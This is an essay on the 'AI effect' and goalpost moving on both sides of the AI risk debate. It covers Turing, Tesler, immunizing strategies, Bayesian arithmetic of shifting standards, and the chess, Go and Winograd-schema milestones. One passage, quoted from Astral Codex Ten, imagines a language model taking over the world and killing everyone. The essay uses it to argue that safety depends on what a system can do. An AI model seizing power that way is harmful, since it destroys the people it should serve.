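# Moved goalposts on both sides of the AI risk debate: the AI effect and explained-away quiet outcomes

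## What the AI effect is and why it matters to the debate on AI risk

When programmers first got a computer to play good checkers, critics replied that playing checkers was not thinking. This is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a capability as intelligence once a machine has it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have complained about this for decades, most famously over chess and more recently over language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

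The complaint often comes with an accusation of goalpost moving, which means changing what would count as success or as evidence after the result is known. This is easily confused with the AI effect, which is a shift in what people in general treat as intelligence. Goalpost moving is something a particular person does, so the accuser has to show that this person accepted the old standard. Critics can produce the AI effect without any of them changing their mind, if those who were impressed by computer checkers stop commenting and those who never cared about it speak up.

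The AI effect matters to the debate on AI risk because it affects how people judge danger. Some people dismiss warnings about AI by saying that the machines are not really intelligent, and the AI effect can let them keep saying so however much the machines improve. Critics accuse those who give the warnings of a similar habit of explaining it away when the harm does not come.

### Early statements of the idea

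The idea is older than its name. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed judging a machine by whether its typed answers could pass for a person's, collected the things that people said no machine would ever do. People who raised this objection would grant that machines could do everything mentioned so far, but insist that nobody would ever make one do X. Turing's long list of examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He thought that people reached these beliefs by induction. They had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and built for narrow purposes, and concluded that every possible machine would have the same limits. He compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

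A list of predicted failures is not yet the AI effect, since a prediction can simply turn out wrong. Turing came closer when he wrote that people are little impressed by an argument that a machine could do one of these things, even with a description of how, because they think that the method, which has to be mechanical, "is really rather base". He suspected that many of the objections were really about consciousness. Later in the paper he compared the mind to an onion. When people can explain a mental operation mechanically, they decide that it is not part of the real mind and strip it off like a skin. Turing asked whether the stripping would ever reach a real mind or would end at a last skin with nothing inside.

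Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who went on to design user interfaces at the research centre Xerox PARC, summed up this idea in one line around 1970. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as Tesler's Theorem, and it has circulated ever since as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". But in *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler gave his actual words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He reasoned that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to it, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

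Tesler's and Turing's explanations of the AI effect lead to different expectations. If Tesler is right that pride in being human drives it, people should discount the feats of crows and chimpanzees as readily as those of computers, whether or not anyone knows how they work. If Turing is right that contempt for mechanism drives it, people should discount a feat only once it has been explained.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in effect agreed with Turing. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) quoted his remark that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". His older MIT colleague Marvin Minsky had gone further in the early 1960s. He suspected that "intelligence" meant little more than the performances people respect but don't understand, and he thought that human thinking might lose its mystery in the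 same way once someone explained it. If Minsky was right, the AI effect follows from what the word "intelligence" means, not from a mistake about machines, and it would apply to people too.

The historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote *Machines Who Think*, is the usual source for the checkers example. In the version of her sentence that the technology blog Daring Fireball (2016) reproduced without her name, "every time somebody figured out how to make a computer do something", a chorus of critics said "That's not thinking". In an essay for the website Edge, McCorduck called the central issue "the social, not scientific, definition of 'thinking'". She observed that machines do not yet think like Einstein, but neither do most people, and nobody questions those people's humanity for it.

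### Losing the label and losing the credit

The term "AI effect" can mean that people stop calling a technique AI, or that they stop counting a feat as a sign of intelligence. The misquoted version of Tesler's line describes the first meaning, and the version he stood by describes the second.

Prospect was mostly describing the loss of the label. Once engineers had turned handwriting recognition into a useful product, people decided that it had never been AI, and the magazine called this a "repeated moving of the conceptual goalposts". It listed other technologies that had begun as AI research and were in routine use by 2002, including vision systems that sort mail by reading handwritten postcodes and neural networks that watched for fraud at nine of the ten largest American credit-card companies. Researchers had also been dropping the term AI since the late 1980s in favour of narrower names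 such as "neural networks" and "agent technology", after years in which the field had promised too much. The news article *Winning car needs no driver* reported the same complaint from AI experts, that people no longer consider a project AI once it succeeds, along with Brooks's comment that AI is all around and "People just don't notice it." People can overlook a technology, or call it something else, without holding any view about whether it is intelligent.

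The loss of credit goes back to how the field chose its problems. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, contrasted two definitions of AI. John McCarthy, who helped to found the field, called it the science and engineering of making intelligent machines. Minsky called it the science of making machines do tasks "that would require intelligence if done by" humans. Most research has followed Minsky's definition, which turns every such task into a proxy test. Doing the task well counts as a sign of intelligence because the two go together in humans, but a machine may do it in a way that humans do not. According to Hernández-Orallo, the AI effect occurs when a system solves a task "without full-fledged intelligence" and people stop regarding that task as an AI problem. On this account, the critics are sometimes correct, because they have learned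 that the task was a poor proxy for intelligence.

Only the loss of credit bears on AI risk, because what people think a system's feats are evidence of directly affects what they think it might do next. Labeling a product "AI" doesn't make anyone safer or less safe.

It is often hard to tell from a single remark whether anyone has moved a goalpost. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) describes a dinner with the entrepreneur Aleks Jakulin, who was impressed by the new language models but said they were clearly not intelligent. This reminded the blogger of the old saying about AI, and it may well be a case of the AI effect. But the anecdote doesn't include what Jakulin would have accepted as intelligent ten years earlier, so it can't show that he moved the goalposts. Some critics plainly have not moved theirs. The essayist in The American Scholar's *No Ghost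 in the Machine*, a self-described critic of the idea that computers think, relied on Ada Lovelace's 1843 statement that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The essayist read this as saying that a computer can do *all* that people know how to instruct it to do, which is why computers keep performing feats that look like thinking while critics keep denying that they think. That standard hasn't changed since 1843, but no feat could ever meet it, because any success shows only that somebody knew how to give the order.

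The ELIZA effect is the opposite error, the tendency to credit a machine with more understanding than it has. It is named after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. Some users came to believe that ELIZA understood them, even when they knew how simple it was. The ELIZA effect complicates the accusation against critics, because a person who stops believing that a chatbot understands them after learning how it works looks from outside exactly like a person showing the AI effect, even when the change of mind is correct, as it was with ELIZA.

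### Two kinds of skeptic

"AI skeptic" can mean two kinds of people. Capability skeptics doubt that AI systems are, or soon will be, intelligent in the sense that matters. Risk skeptics doubt that AI threatens a catastrophe, whatever they think of its capabilities. Risk skeptics disagree with warners, who say publicly that AI may cause severe or catastrophic harm. The best-known warners, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are alarmed because they think AI systems are becoming very capable.

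A person can doubt AI's capabilities without doubting its risks, or the reverse. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to improve nearly everything people do and rejects the idea that it will destroy humanity, so he is a risk skeptic only. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models do not reason reliably, and has pressed governments to regulate them because of the damage they could do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds both doubts. He thinks language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence and that fears of extinction are misplaced.

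Public argument tends to flatten this. In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted AI's critics into two camps, one holding that AI "is real and dangerous" and the other that it "is fake and it sucks". In that scheme anyone who doubts the capabilities lands on the far side from anyone who fears the technology. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, writing as a member of the movement that Newton had described, replied with a longer list of camps:

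- Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, who held that language models match patterns well but are weak at reasoning, at forming abstractions and at solving novel problems. Many of them thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, was achievable by other means than simply making language models bigger.
- Linguists and neuroscientists such as Tom McCoy and Ev Fedorenko, who held that a model can reproduce the surface of language without understanding it.
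- Critics of AI in art and literature, such as the writer Ted Chiang.
- Critics of AI in schools, such as Audrey Watters.
- Scholars of technology and society, whom Riley called "the DAIR wing" after the Distributed AI Research Institute.

Riley asked whether the scientists, artists and teachers believed that AI was fake or that it sucked, and answered no for all three groups. The teachers are the clearest case, since a tool that did not work would not tempt students to skip the effort of thinking. The scientists are skeptical of AI's capabilities, at least those of the language models of 2024, but that does not establish what any of them thinks about catastrophe.

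### From "not intelligent" to "not dangerous"

The argument that joins the two doubts is usually made quickly, but it has three steps. An AI system could cause a catastrophe only by outplanning or outwitting people, doing that takes real intelligence, and today's systems and their likely successors don't have it. The AI effect bears on the last step. Each new feat should count somewhat against the claim that the machines lack real intelligence. If people instead decide each time that the feat never required real intelligence, the evidence against the claim never accumulates, and they can go on concluding that there is nothing to fear however much AI progresses.

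The weak point is the middle step. In a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, copied on the wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter*, a future language model takes over the world and kills everyone. Alien archaeologists study the remains millennia later. They find that the training data included Alexander the Great and Caesar, conclude that the model was only matching patterns in what such men had done, and report that it never showed any true intelligence. Their conclusion doesn't change the fact that the model killed everyone. Safety depends on what a system can bring about, whether or not its inner workings count as intelligence.

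Capability skepticism still bears on risk. The cognitive scientists on Riley's list claimed that language models would fail at certain things, especially novel problems. If a system can't cope with situations unlike its training data, it would probably be bad at conquest, and that is a good reason to worry less. But evidence can overturn that reason, since it no longer applies to a model that begins to solve novel problems. The critic in The American Scholar, who would deny that a computer thinks no matter what it did, makes no claim about what it will do, and so gives no grounds for expecting it to be harmless.

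### The charge against those who warn

Critics accuse people who warn of AI risk of moving the goalposts too, by explaining that a harm that failed to occur was prevented, is merely late, or is happening out of sight, so that no outcome can ever count against them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman call this kind of explanation an immunizing strategy, an argument added to a belief from outside that shields it from evidence or criticism. But the claim of prevention is sometimes true, and successful prevention makes a warning look false, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to repair software that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900, a fault known as Y2K. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger was never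 that great.

Capability skeptics say that the machine only looks intelligent, while people who warn about AI risk say that the world only looks safe. Either may be right, but it is easy to examine the other side's explanation closely and accept one's own without checking. Readers who reject "the precautions worked" because nobody can check it should be equally hard on "it is only matching patterns" when the speaker cannot name a result that would show otherwise. If they accept that skeptics may learn from chess that chess was a bad test, they should also accept that warners may learn from a year without the predicted harm that they were wrong about the timing. In both cases, it helps to know what the person said, before the result came in, would count as evidence.

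## When a changed standard protects a belief from evidence

Someone who changes a standard after seeing the result may have learned that the old one was bad, or may just dislike the result. Philosophers of science have tried to tell these two cases apart for about a century. Boudry and Braeckman's 2011 paper on immunizing strategies is part of that effort. Boudry included a version of the paper, with examples mostly from pseudoscience, in his 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Here be Dragons*.

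### Immunizing strategies and defense mechanisms

Boudry and Braeckman distinguish two things that make a belief system more or less invulnerable to rational argument or evidence. An immunizing strategy is independent of the system it protects, while an epistemic defense mechanism is a structural feature of the system itself. An astrologer who predicts from a birth date, fails, and then blames the stars at the moment of conception is using an immunizing strategy, because the excuse comes from outside the original system. Psychoanalysis has an epistemic defense mechanism. Freud held that everyone represses certain wishes and resists learning about them, so his theory already allowed him to explain his critics' objections as more resistance.

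The boundary between the two is blurry. Some parapsychologists say that psychic powers evade testing, and it's hard to know whether they are excusing a failed experiment or stating one of their central findings. Boudry thinks believers often make these moves without planning them, even though the word "strategy" suggests cunning.

The two philosophers sorted strategies and mechanisms together into five types:

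- Ambiguous claims and moving targets. When the Second Coming that Jehovah's Witnesses had predicted for 1873–74 did not happen, they argued that Christ had returned as an invisible spirit.
- Unseen causes that people infer only from the outcome. A water diviner left his failures out of his success rate on the grounds that his powers had not been working at those times, so he had only been guessing.
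- Conspiracy thinking, which turns contrary or missing evidence into support. David Jacobs, a historian who believes in alien abductions, explained the weak evidence for them by saying that the aliens cloud their victims' memories.
- Changing the rules of the debate. Some alternative therapists reject clinical trials because every patient is unique, which would make it pointless to compare groups of patients.
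- Invisible escape clauses. Some parapsychologists explained failed experiments by proposing that skeptical observers give off a negative force that cancels psychic powers.

The AI effect mostly falls under moving targets. A capability skeptic might say that good chess takes intelligence, then say after a computer wins that it never took *real* intelligence. The skeptic has changed what "intelligence" covers. If the skeptic then says that nothing a machine does could ever show intelligence, that changes the rules of the debate. Some versions are defense mechanisms, with the protection built in from the start. Tesler's line defines intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, so no machine can ever have it. The essayist in The American Scholar holds that a computer's success only ever shows that somebody knew how to instruct it.

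A prevention claim is an escape clause when the only evidence that the precautions worked is that nothing happened, since nothing would also have happened if the danger had never existed. Precautions usually leave other evidence, such as budgets, repaired software and people who can describe what they fixed, while the parapsychologists' negative force leaves no trace apart from the failed experiment. Boudry draws a similar contrast between magic and science. A healer can always blame a failed ritual on a broken taboo, and a scientist can also explain away an odd observation under a microscope, but the scientist has other ways to check the explanation.

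### Four questions about a changed standard

Scientists test every theory together with side assumptions, for instance about their instruments, so they can't rule out changing those assumptions. Popper (1957), in *Science*, objected to saving a refuted theory by adding an assumption just for that purpose. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he required that an added assumption make the theory easier to refute, and that anyone who changes a definition test the theory again as if it were new. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, required each change to predict some new fact and called changes that only remove a contradiction "linguistic".

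The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier met both requirements twice, with opposite results. Gershman (2018) recounts in *How to never be wrong* that the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory of gravity. In 1845 Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the mismatch, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, and died believing in it. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without it. Vulcan was still a respectable guess, because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet.

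These requirements apply to theories, and an accusation of goalpost moving is about a person, so it also matters who said what and when. Four questions cover both:

1. Did the same speaker commit to the old standard before the result?
2. Is the result the speaker's only reason for changing it?
3. Could some future result count against the speaker's belief under the new standard?
4. Does the speaker apply the new standard to humans too?

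A changed standard can be legitimate even when the person changing it wants to save a belief, since people who look for a good reason sometimes find one. According to Boudry, the trouble starts when saving the belief is the only reason. He suggests checking whether people apply an excuse consistently. The astrologer who brings up the moment of conception after a failed prediction never mentions it after a successful one. By the same logic, I would be suspicious of a skeptic who calls a test meaningless once a machine passes it but cited machines' failures on it the year before.

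Comparing AI with humans can show that a standard is one people would fail too. If a chatbot doesn't understand history because it only recombines what it has read, a student who learned history entirely from books may not understand it either. Sometimes a different standard for AI is justified, but the person applying it should be able to name the relevant difference. For example, a language model might have done something close to memorizing every past paper before a law exam, which no person can do. In disputes about harm, there is usually no human to compare, so the equivalent test is whether someone who excuses a failed prediction would accept the same excuse from other people whose predictions failed.

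The ARC-AGI puzzle tests are a harder case. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and built a test of it. The best systems scored around 5%, while people scored near the maximum. OpenAI's o3 model reached about 80% in late 2024, and harder versions followed in 2025 and March 2026. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 defended the new versions on Lakatos's grounds, because each one specifies in advance what a machine would have to do. On this view, critics move the goalposts when they only add denials to protect the conclusion that AI isn't intelligent.

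Chollet's tests fare well on most of the four questions. The definition behind them predates the results, people can take them, and machines can do well on them. By gus1365199's account, leading models needed only about a year to approach human level on the second version. But if the designer answers every pass with a harder test, no pass threatens the belief that machines lack general intelligence unless the designer also says which one would overturn it. The defense in *Summits and Goalposts* does not resolve this problem.

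### Contradictions between different people

People who accuse others of moving the goalposts often don't check whether the same person held both standards. One critic might say that a machine will be intelligent when it can hold a conversation, and years later a different critic might say that conversation proves nothing. If a reader attributes both remarks to "the skeptics", the skeptics seem to have contradicted themselves.

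Internet users call this mistake the Goomba fallacy. According to Know Your Meme's *What Is ‘The Goomba Fallacy’?* (2025), it began with a January 2024 comic in which two people post conflicting opinions and a third, mistaking them for one confused crowd, concludes that everyone else is stupid. The name comes from another user's suggestion to redraw the characters as Goombas, the mushroom-like enemies in the Super Mario games.

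Even a careful poll of critics can produce the illusion. Suppose that a machine has apparently passed some test, and that critics fall into three equal groups:

| | Passing the test shows intelligence | The machine really passed | The machine is intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second group | Yes | No, the test was unfair | No |
| Third group | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

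Each group is consistent, but a majority accepts the test, a majority accepts that it was passed, and a majority rejects the conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Someone who knew only the majority views would think the critics were being evasive, even though no critic had changed position or contradicted themselves.

A claim that "we" moved the goalposts may not show that any one person did. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the writer agrees with a friend who said that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike in its intelligence, and that the goalposts shift whenever AI improves. That may be true of the public as a whole, but the friend was guessing what people in 1995 would have said and didn't identify anyone whose standard has changed since. Critics of people who warn about AI risk can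 make the same mistake when they combine one person's early date for a disaster with another person's excuse for why it hasn't happened.

### The arithmetic of changing a standard after the result

Probability theory can show exactly what is wrong with changing a standard only when the result is unwelcome. Suppose a skeptic gives a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a certain machine is generally intelligent. The skeptic says that a generally intelligent machine would pass a certain test with probability 0.8, and any other machine with probability 0.05.

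By the skeptic's own figures, 100 out of 1,000 machines like this one are generally intelligent, and 80 of those pass. Of the other 900, 45 pass. Since 80 of the 125 machines that pass are generally intelligent, a pass should raise the skeptic's probability that this machine is generally intelligent from 0.1 to 80/125, or 0.64. Of the 875 machines that fail, 20 are generally intelligent, so a failure should lower that probability to 20/875, or about 0.023.

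Now the machine passes, and the skeptic decides that the test was easy after all and that an unintelligent machine would have passed with probability 0.6. If so, 540 of the 900 unintelligent machines pass, and the probability that this one is intelligent is only 80/620, or about 0.13. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a pass is if the machine is intelligent than if it isn't, has dropped from 16 to 1.33, so a result that should have changed the skeptic's mind has had little effect.

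There is nothing wrong with the figure of 0.6 in itself. Somebody who had used it all along would also end at 0.13 after a pass. But that person would have treated a failure as weaker evidence too, because an easy test says less about the machines that fail it when many unintelligent machines would pass. The switcher uses the hard-test figure for failures and the easy-test figure for passes:

| | Uses 0.05 throughout | Uses 0.6 throughout | Switches from 0.05 to 0.6 after a pass |
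|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass, judged beforehand | 0.125 | 0.62 | 0.125 |
| Belief after a pass | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.023 | 0.053 | 0.023 |
| Average belief expected after the test | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.036 |

The last row is the average of the skeptic's possible beliefs after the test, each weighted by how likely the skeptic thought it was beforehand. With 0.05 throughout, the average is 0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 0.023, or 0.1, the same as the starting belief. The two always match when people follow the rules of probability. As *polarization is not standard bayesian* puts it, "your prior beliefs must match your best estimate of your later beliefs". Statisticians call this the martingale property, also known as conservation of expected evidence. A skeptic who expected the test to lower the probability on average should have lowered it already.

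For the switcher, the sum is 0.125 × 0.13 + 0.875 × 0.023, or about 0.036. Anyone who knows the switcher's habit can therefore predict before the test begins that it will, on average, make the switcher more skeptical. The practice is biased whether or not the machine is intelligent. The same arithmetic applies to warners who decide only after a quiet outcome that such an outcome was likely all along.

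The bias grows with repetition. If a machine passes three such independent tests, someone who keeps to 0.05 should end up about 99.8% sure that it is generally intelligent, while the switcher would be 21% sure.

But staying skeptical after a pass doesn't prove that someone has switched. A person who started at 0.01 and kept every other figure fixed would reach only 0.14 after one pass, almost the same as the switcher. Gershman makes this point about beliefs in general. When a result contradicts a well-supported belief combined with a shakier side assumption, it is rational to put most of the blame on the assumption, and doing so need not involve wishful thinking. After one test, the two skeptics can be told apart only by the figures they gave beforehand. Further passes would also separate them, because the one who began at 0.01 would reach 0.976 after three.

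### When the rewriting is legitimate

The original 0.05 was an average over all the ways an unintelligent machine might pass, and a skeptic can learn which of them happened. Suppose the skeptic had allowed a 5% chance that the test questions had leaked into the machine's training data. An unintelligent machine would pass with probability 0.6 if they had leaked and about 0.02 if they had not. Weighted by the chance of a leak, these average to the original 0.05. Suppose also that a leak is unrelated to whether the machine is intelligent and doesn't change an intelligent machine's chances of passing.

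After a pass, the skeptic should be at 0.64 and should raise the probability of a leak to about 25%, because leaks make a pass more likely. If somebody then checks the training data and finds the questions there, 0.6 is the right figure and the skeptic can properly drop to 0.13. If they find no leak, the right figure is 0.02 and the skeptic has to rise to about 0.81. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.64, so the check is fair. The switcher drops to 0.13 without checking, and so avoids the possibility of having to rise to 0.81.

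When someone changes a standard after a machine meets it, it matters whether that result is their only reason. Evidence about how the machine passed can emerge later and still be independent of the pass, provided that the investigation could have come out the other way. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus pointed to details of an experiment in which a language model had passed for human. ChatGPT without special instructions did worse than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. The system did well only when instructed to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang.

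The instructions are weak evidence that the model lacked intelligence, since a human impostor would want a cover story too. ELIZA's score is better evidence against the test. Nobody thinks ELIZA understood anything, so if judges took it for human more often than ChatGPT, their verdicts were a poor guide to understanding. A skeptic can reasonably conclude from this that an unintelligent machine is more likely to pass than they had thought, but they should then also stop treating earlier chatbots' failures on the same test as strong evidence that those chatbots weren't intelligent.

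## What was said before and after machines reached each milestone

People who complain about moved goalposts rarely give names or dates. For six well-known milestones, enough is on record to check who set the standard, what the machine then did, and whether the same person later changed the standard.

### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published in 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He wrote that a program that good would need general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He labeled this a speculation.

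World champion Garry Kasparov played two matches against IBM's chess computers that tested that claim. In February 1996, Deep Blue won the first game but lost the match 4–2, as Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* reported. In May 1997, Deep Blue's successor won 3.5–2.5. Kasparov had never lost a match before, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*.

Hofstadter publicly changed his mind about chess after the match that Kasparov won. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said in a New York Times article from February 1996, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he thought a program could bypass deep thinking, just as a machine can fly without flapping its wings. His book had ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit.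 He now placed it below them because he thought they required a soul.

This is one of the clearest changes of standard on record, because one person held both views and said so. The timing counts slightly in his favor, since he spoke fifteen months before the machine won a match, although he said that the progress of chess computers over the previous decade had persuaded him. He also had a reason besides the result. His 1979 claim was about what kind of program could win, and by 1996 he could see that a narrow program was getting close by searching enormous numbers of positions. That taught him something about chess, but nothing Deep Blue did supports the second half of his new standard, that music requires a soul.

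Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Hofstadter's book after the 1996 match, a year before Kasparov's defeat. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, he declared its speculation thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it couldn't explain what checkmate was or determine whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. But Davis also thought the match had proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to find the program's weaknesses, and the ability to step back like this is the theme of Hofstadter's book. Davis added that this point would stand even if the next program won.

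Davis counted Kasparov's 1996 win as proof of the power of abstraction and announced in advance that a defeat wouldn't matter. He therefore didn't change his standard after the result, but if the win was evidence for the power of abstraction, a loss had to be evidence against it. A reasoner who can abstract may be far more adaptable than one who can't, whoever wins at chess, though in that case the 1996 match didn't prove it.

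Other people who commented on Deep Blue kept to their earlier views. The philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. He compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and insisted that human intelligence requires consciousness. Herbert Simon, who had worked on chess programs in the 1950s, readily said that Deep Blue was thinking. He had expected programs to reach the top by being selective about which moves to examine, as people are, and he admitted that brute force had contributed more than he foresaw. He still gave the machine credit because, he argued, it was selective too. Someone who objects when skeptics change their standards might ask whether Simon had relaxed his own.

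After Deep Blue's victory, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) described a rush to assure the public that the computer wasn't intelligent. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, admitted he had been wrong a year earlier when he told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He agreed that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognize a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular argument that it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of small steps that are not themselves intelligent, so a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind to anyone who examined those steps. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied before. People call this insight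 because the right position simply occurs to the grandmaster, but a computer making the same comparisons would look blind because everyone could watch it check them one by one.

McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He compared thinking to flapping, one way of getting a result that a machine could get by other means, while McDermott compared it to flying, the result itself. Hofstadter was using a process criterion, a standard based on how a system gets its result as well as on the result. Since the two agreed about what the machine had done, another game of chess could not have settled their disagreement.

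After setting his new standard, Hofstadter did change his mind in response to later evidence. In 1996 he said that chess could not match poetry, music or literature, and that he would find it terrible if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level. In an interview posted in June 2023, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes, he described the collapse of his core beliefs as "a very traumatic experience". He named the steps that had led to it: Kasparov's defeat, programs that beat top Go players, machine translation, fluent answers to hard questions, and "even writing poetry". He thought the systems still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but that this could change very soon.

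Hofstadter had long resisted that conclusion. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* pairs the interview with his earlier verdict on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that "There are no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes". In 1996 he had said that Deep Blue's first win had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent, but by 2023 he counted its victory over Kasparov among the early signs that they were. The AI effect delayed his change of mind by decades.

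### Go

Days after the 1996 match, Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested the board game Go, or a computer that could fill in a tax form without triggering an audit. He evidently expected people to choose a new test and didn't think the choice would mean much.

Two months after Kasparov's defeat, the New York Times published an article about Go, as Wei recounts in *Notch one more for computers*. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the paper that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the game. Part of the reason was that Go offers far more moves per turn than chess, so a search that looks at every continuation is impractical. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, said that brute force was worthless and that a program would have to "play smart like a person". George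 Johnson, the science writer who wrote the article, thought that even decent play would require the kind of intuitive knowledge he called the hallmark of human intelligence.

In 2013 the Go program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, with a four-stone head start. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one without a head start. AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it used neural networks to estimate which moves were promising and who was winning. The networks had learned to do this from records of human games and from millions of games that AlphaGo played against itself.

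Hut's date was wrong by about eighty years, but Fotland's remark about method held up well, because AlphaGo did not win by brute force alone. By the standard in the 1997 article, AlphaGo had earned some credit for a kind of intuition. The reprint in Deccan Herald shows that Johnson opened his article about the match by quoting his earlier one, so he wasn't hiding it. The headline recorded by News Sniffer, *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army*, gave much of the credit to the engineers. Editors usually write headlines, so it is weak evidence of Johnson's own standard.

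The thought behind the headline is common, but it fails if people apply it to human players too. Lee had teachers, rivals and centuries of recorded games behind him, and nobody credits them with his victories. DeepMind's engineers did design AlphaGo's way of learning, which is more than any teacher does for a pupil, but that affects only who deserves the praise, not what AlphaGo could do. Lee said that the match "clearly showed my weaknesses, but not the weakness of humanity".

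Later accounts sometimes leave out that people took these games seriously as tests. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) says that checkers, chess and Go were difficult problems, but that people had not thought solving them was essential to building an intelligent machine. That may be what many researchers thought, but it wasn't the view of Hofstadter in 1979 or the Times in 1997. Davis, the paper's second author, had himself quoted Hofstadter's speculation in a review. For Go, no named person can be shown to have held one standard before the match and a different one after it.

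### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test that a program couldn't dodge with clever conversation. His best-known example is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Readers know at once that "it" means the trophy, or the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the first one in 1972. People get about 95% right. Because the tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, guessing scores 50%, and so does any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun.

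In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wrote in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the test was "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help a program pass it. In Winograd's original example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in a second version, because "they" advocated it, and the program must work out which group "they" refers to. The researchers found it "wildly implausible" that statistics about "feared" and "advocated" could lead a program to the right group each time. A reader has to use knowledge about councillors and demonstrators, and the researchers wrote that doing this is what people informally call thinking.

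At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 similar problems. In 2019, systems beat the test within months. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard 273 sentences in May, and another group reached 90.1% in November. Both groups further trained large language models on pronoun problems, and the second group used about 40,000 of them.

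Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three people who had proposed the test, later joined Kocijan and others in conceding that machines had defeated it, but they denied that the winning systems had common sense. They acknowledged that they had expected success to open the way to machines with abilities unique to human intelligence, and they called the outcome "sobering". By their own account, they changed their view of what passing meant after machines had passed.

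They had evidence that didn't depend on the machines having passed. Other researchers had found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something needs to be repaired or removed, and people usually repair roofs. This flaw is too small to explain the scores, since a system that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would reach only about 57%. Stronger evidence came from a group that tightened the scoring and corrected for what the models could have picked up in training. Performance then dropped significantly. Models that chose the right answer also often failed to choose the right explanation for it. Each of these checks could have come out in the models' favor, so the case resembles that of the skeptic who looks for leaked questions and finds them.

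Critics had also predicted this outcome. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would breed "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it without any understanding. He was, in effect, warning Davis not to repeat the mistake he had made himself about chess. At a conference in 2012 another researcher asked the proposers whether success alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. It turned out that it would not, and saying so then would have spared them later embarrassment. Others suggested making systems explain their answers, but the proposers left this out because they saw no clear way to grade the explanations.

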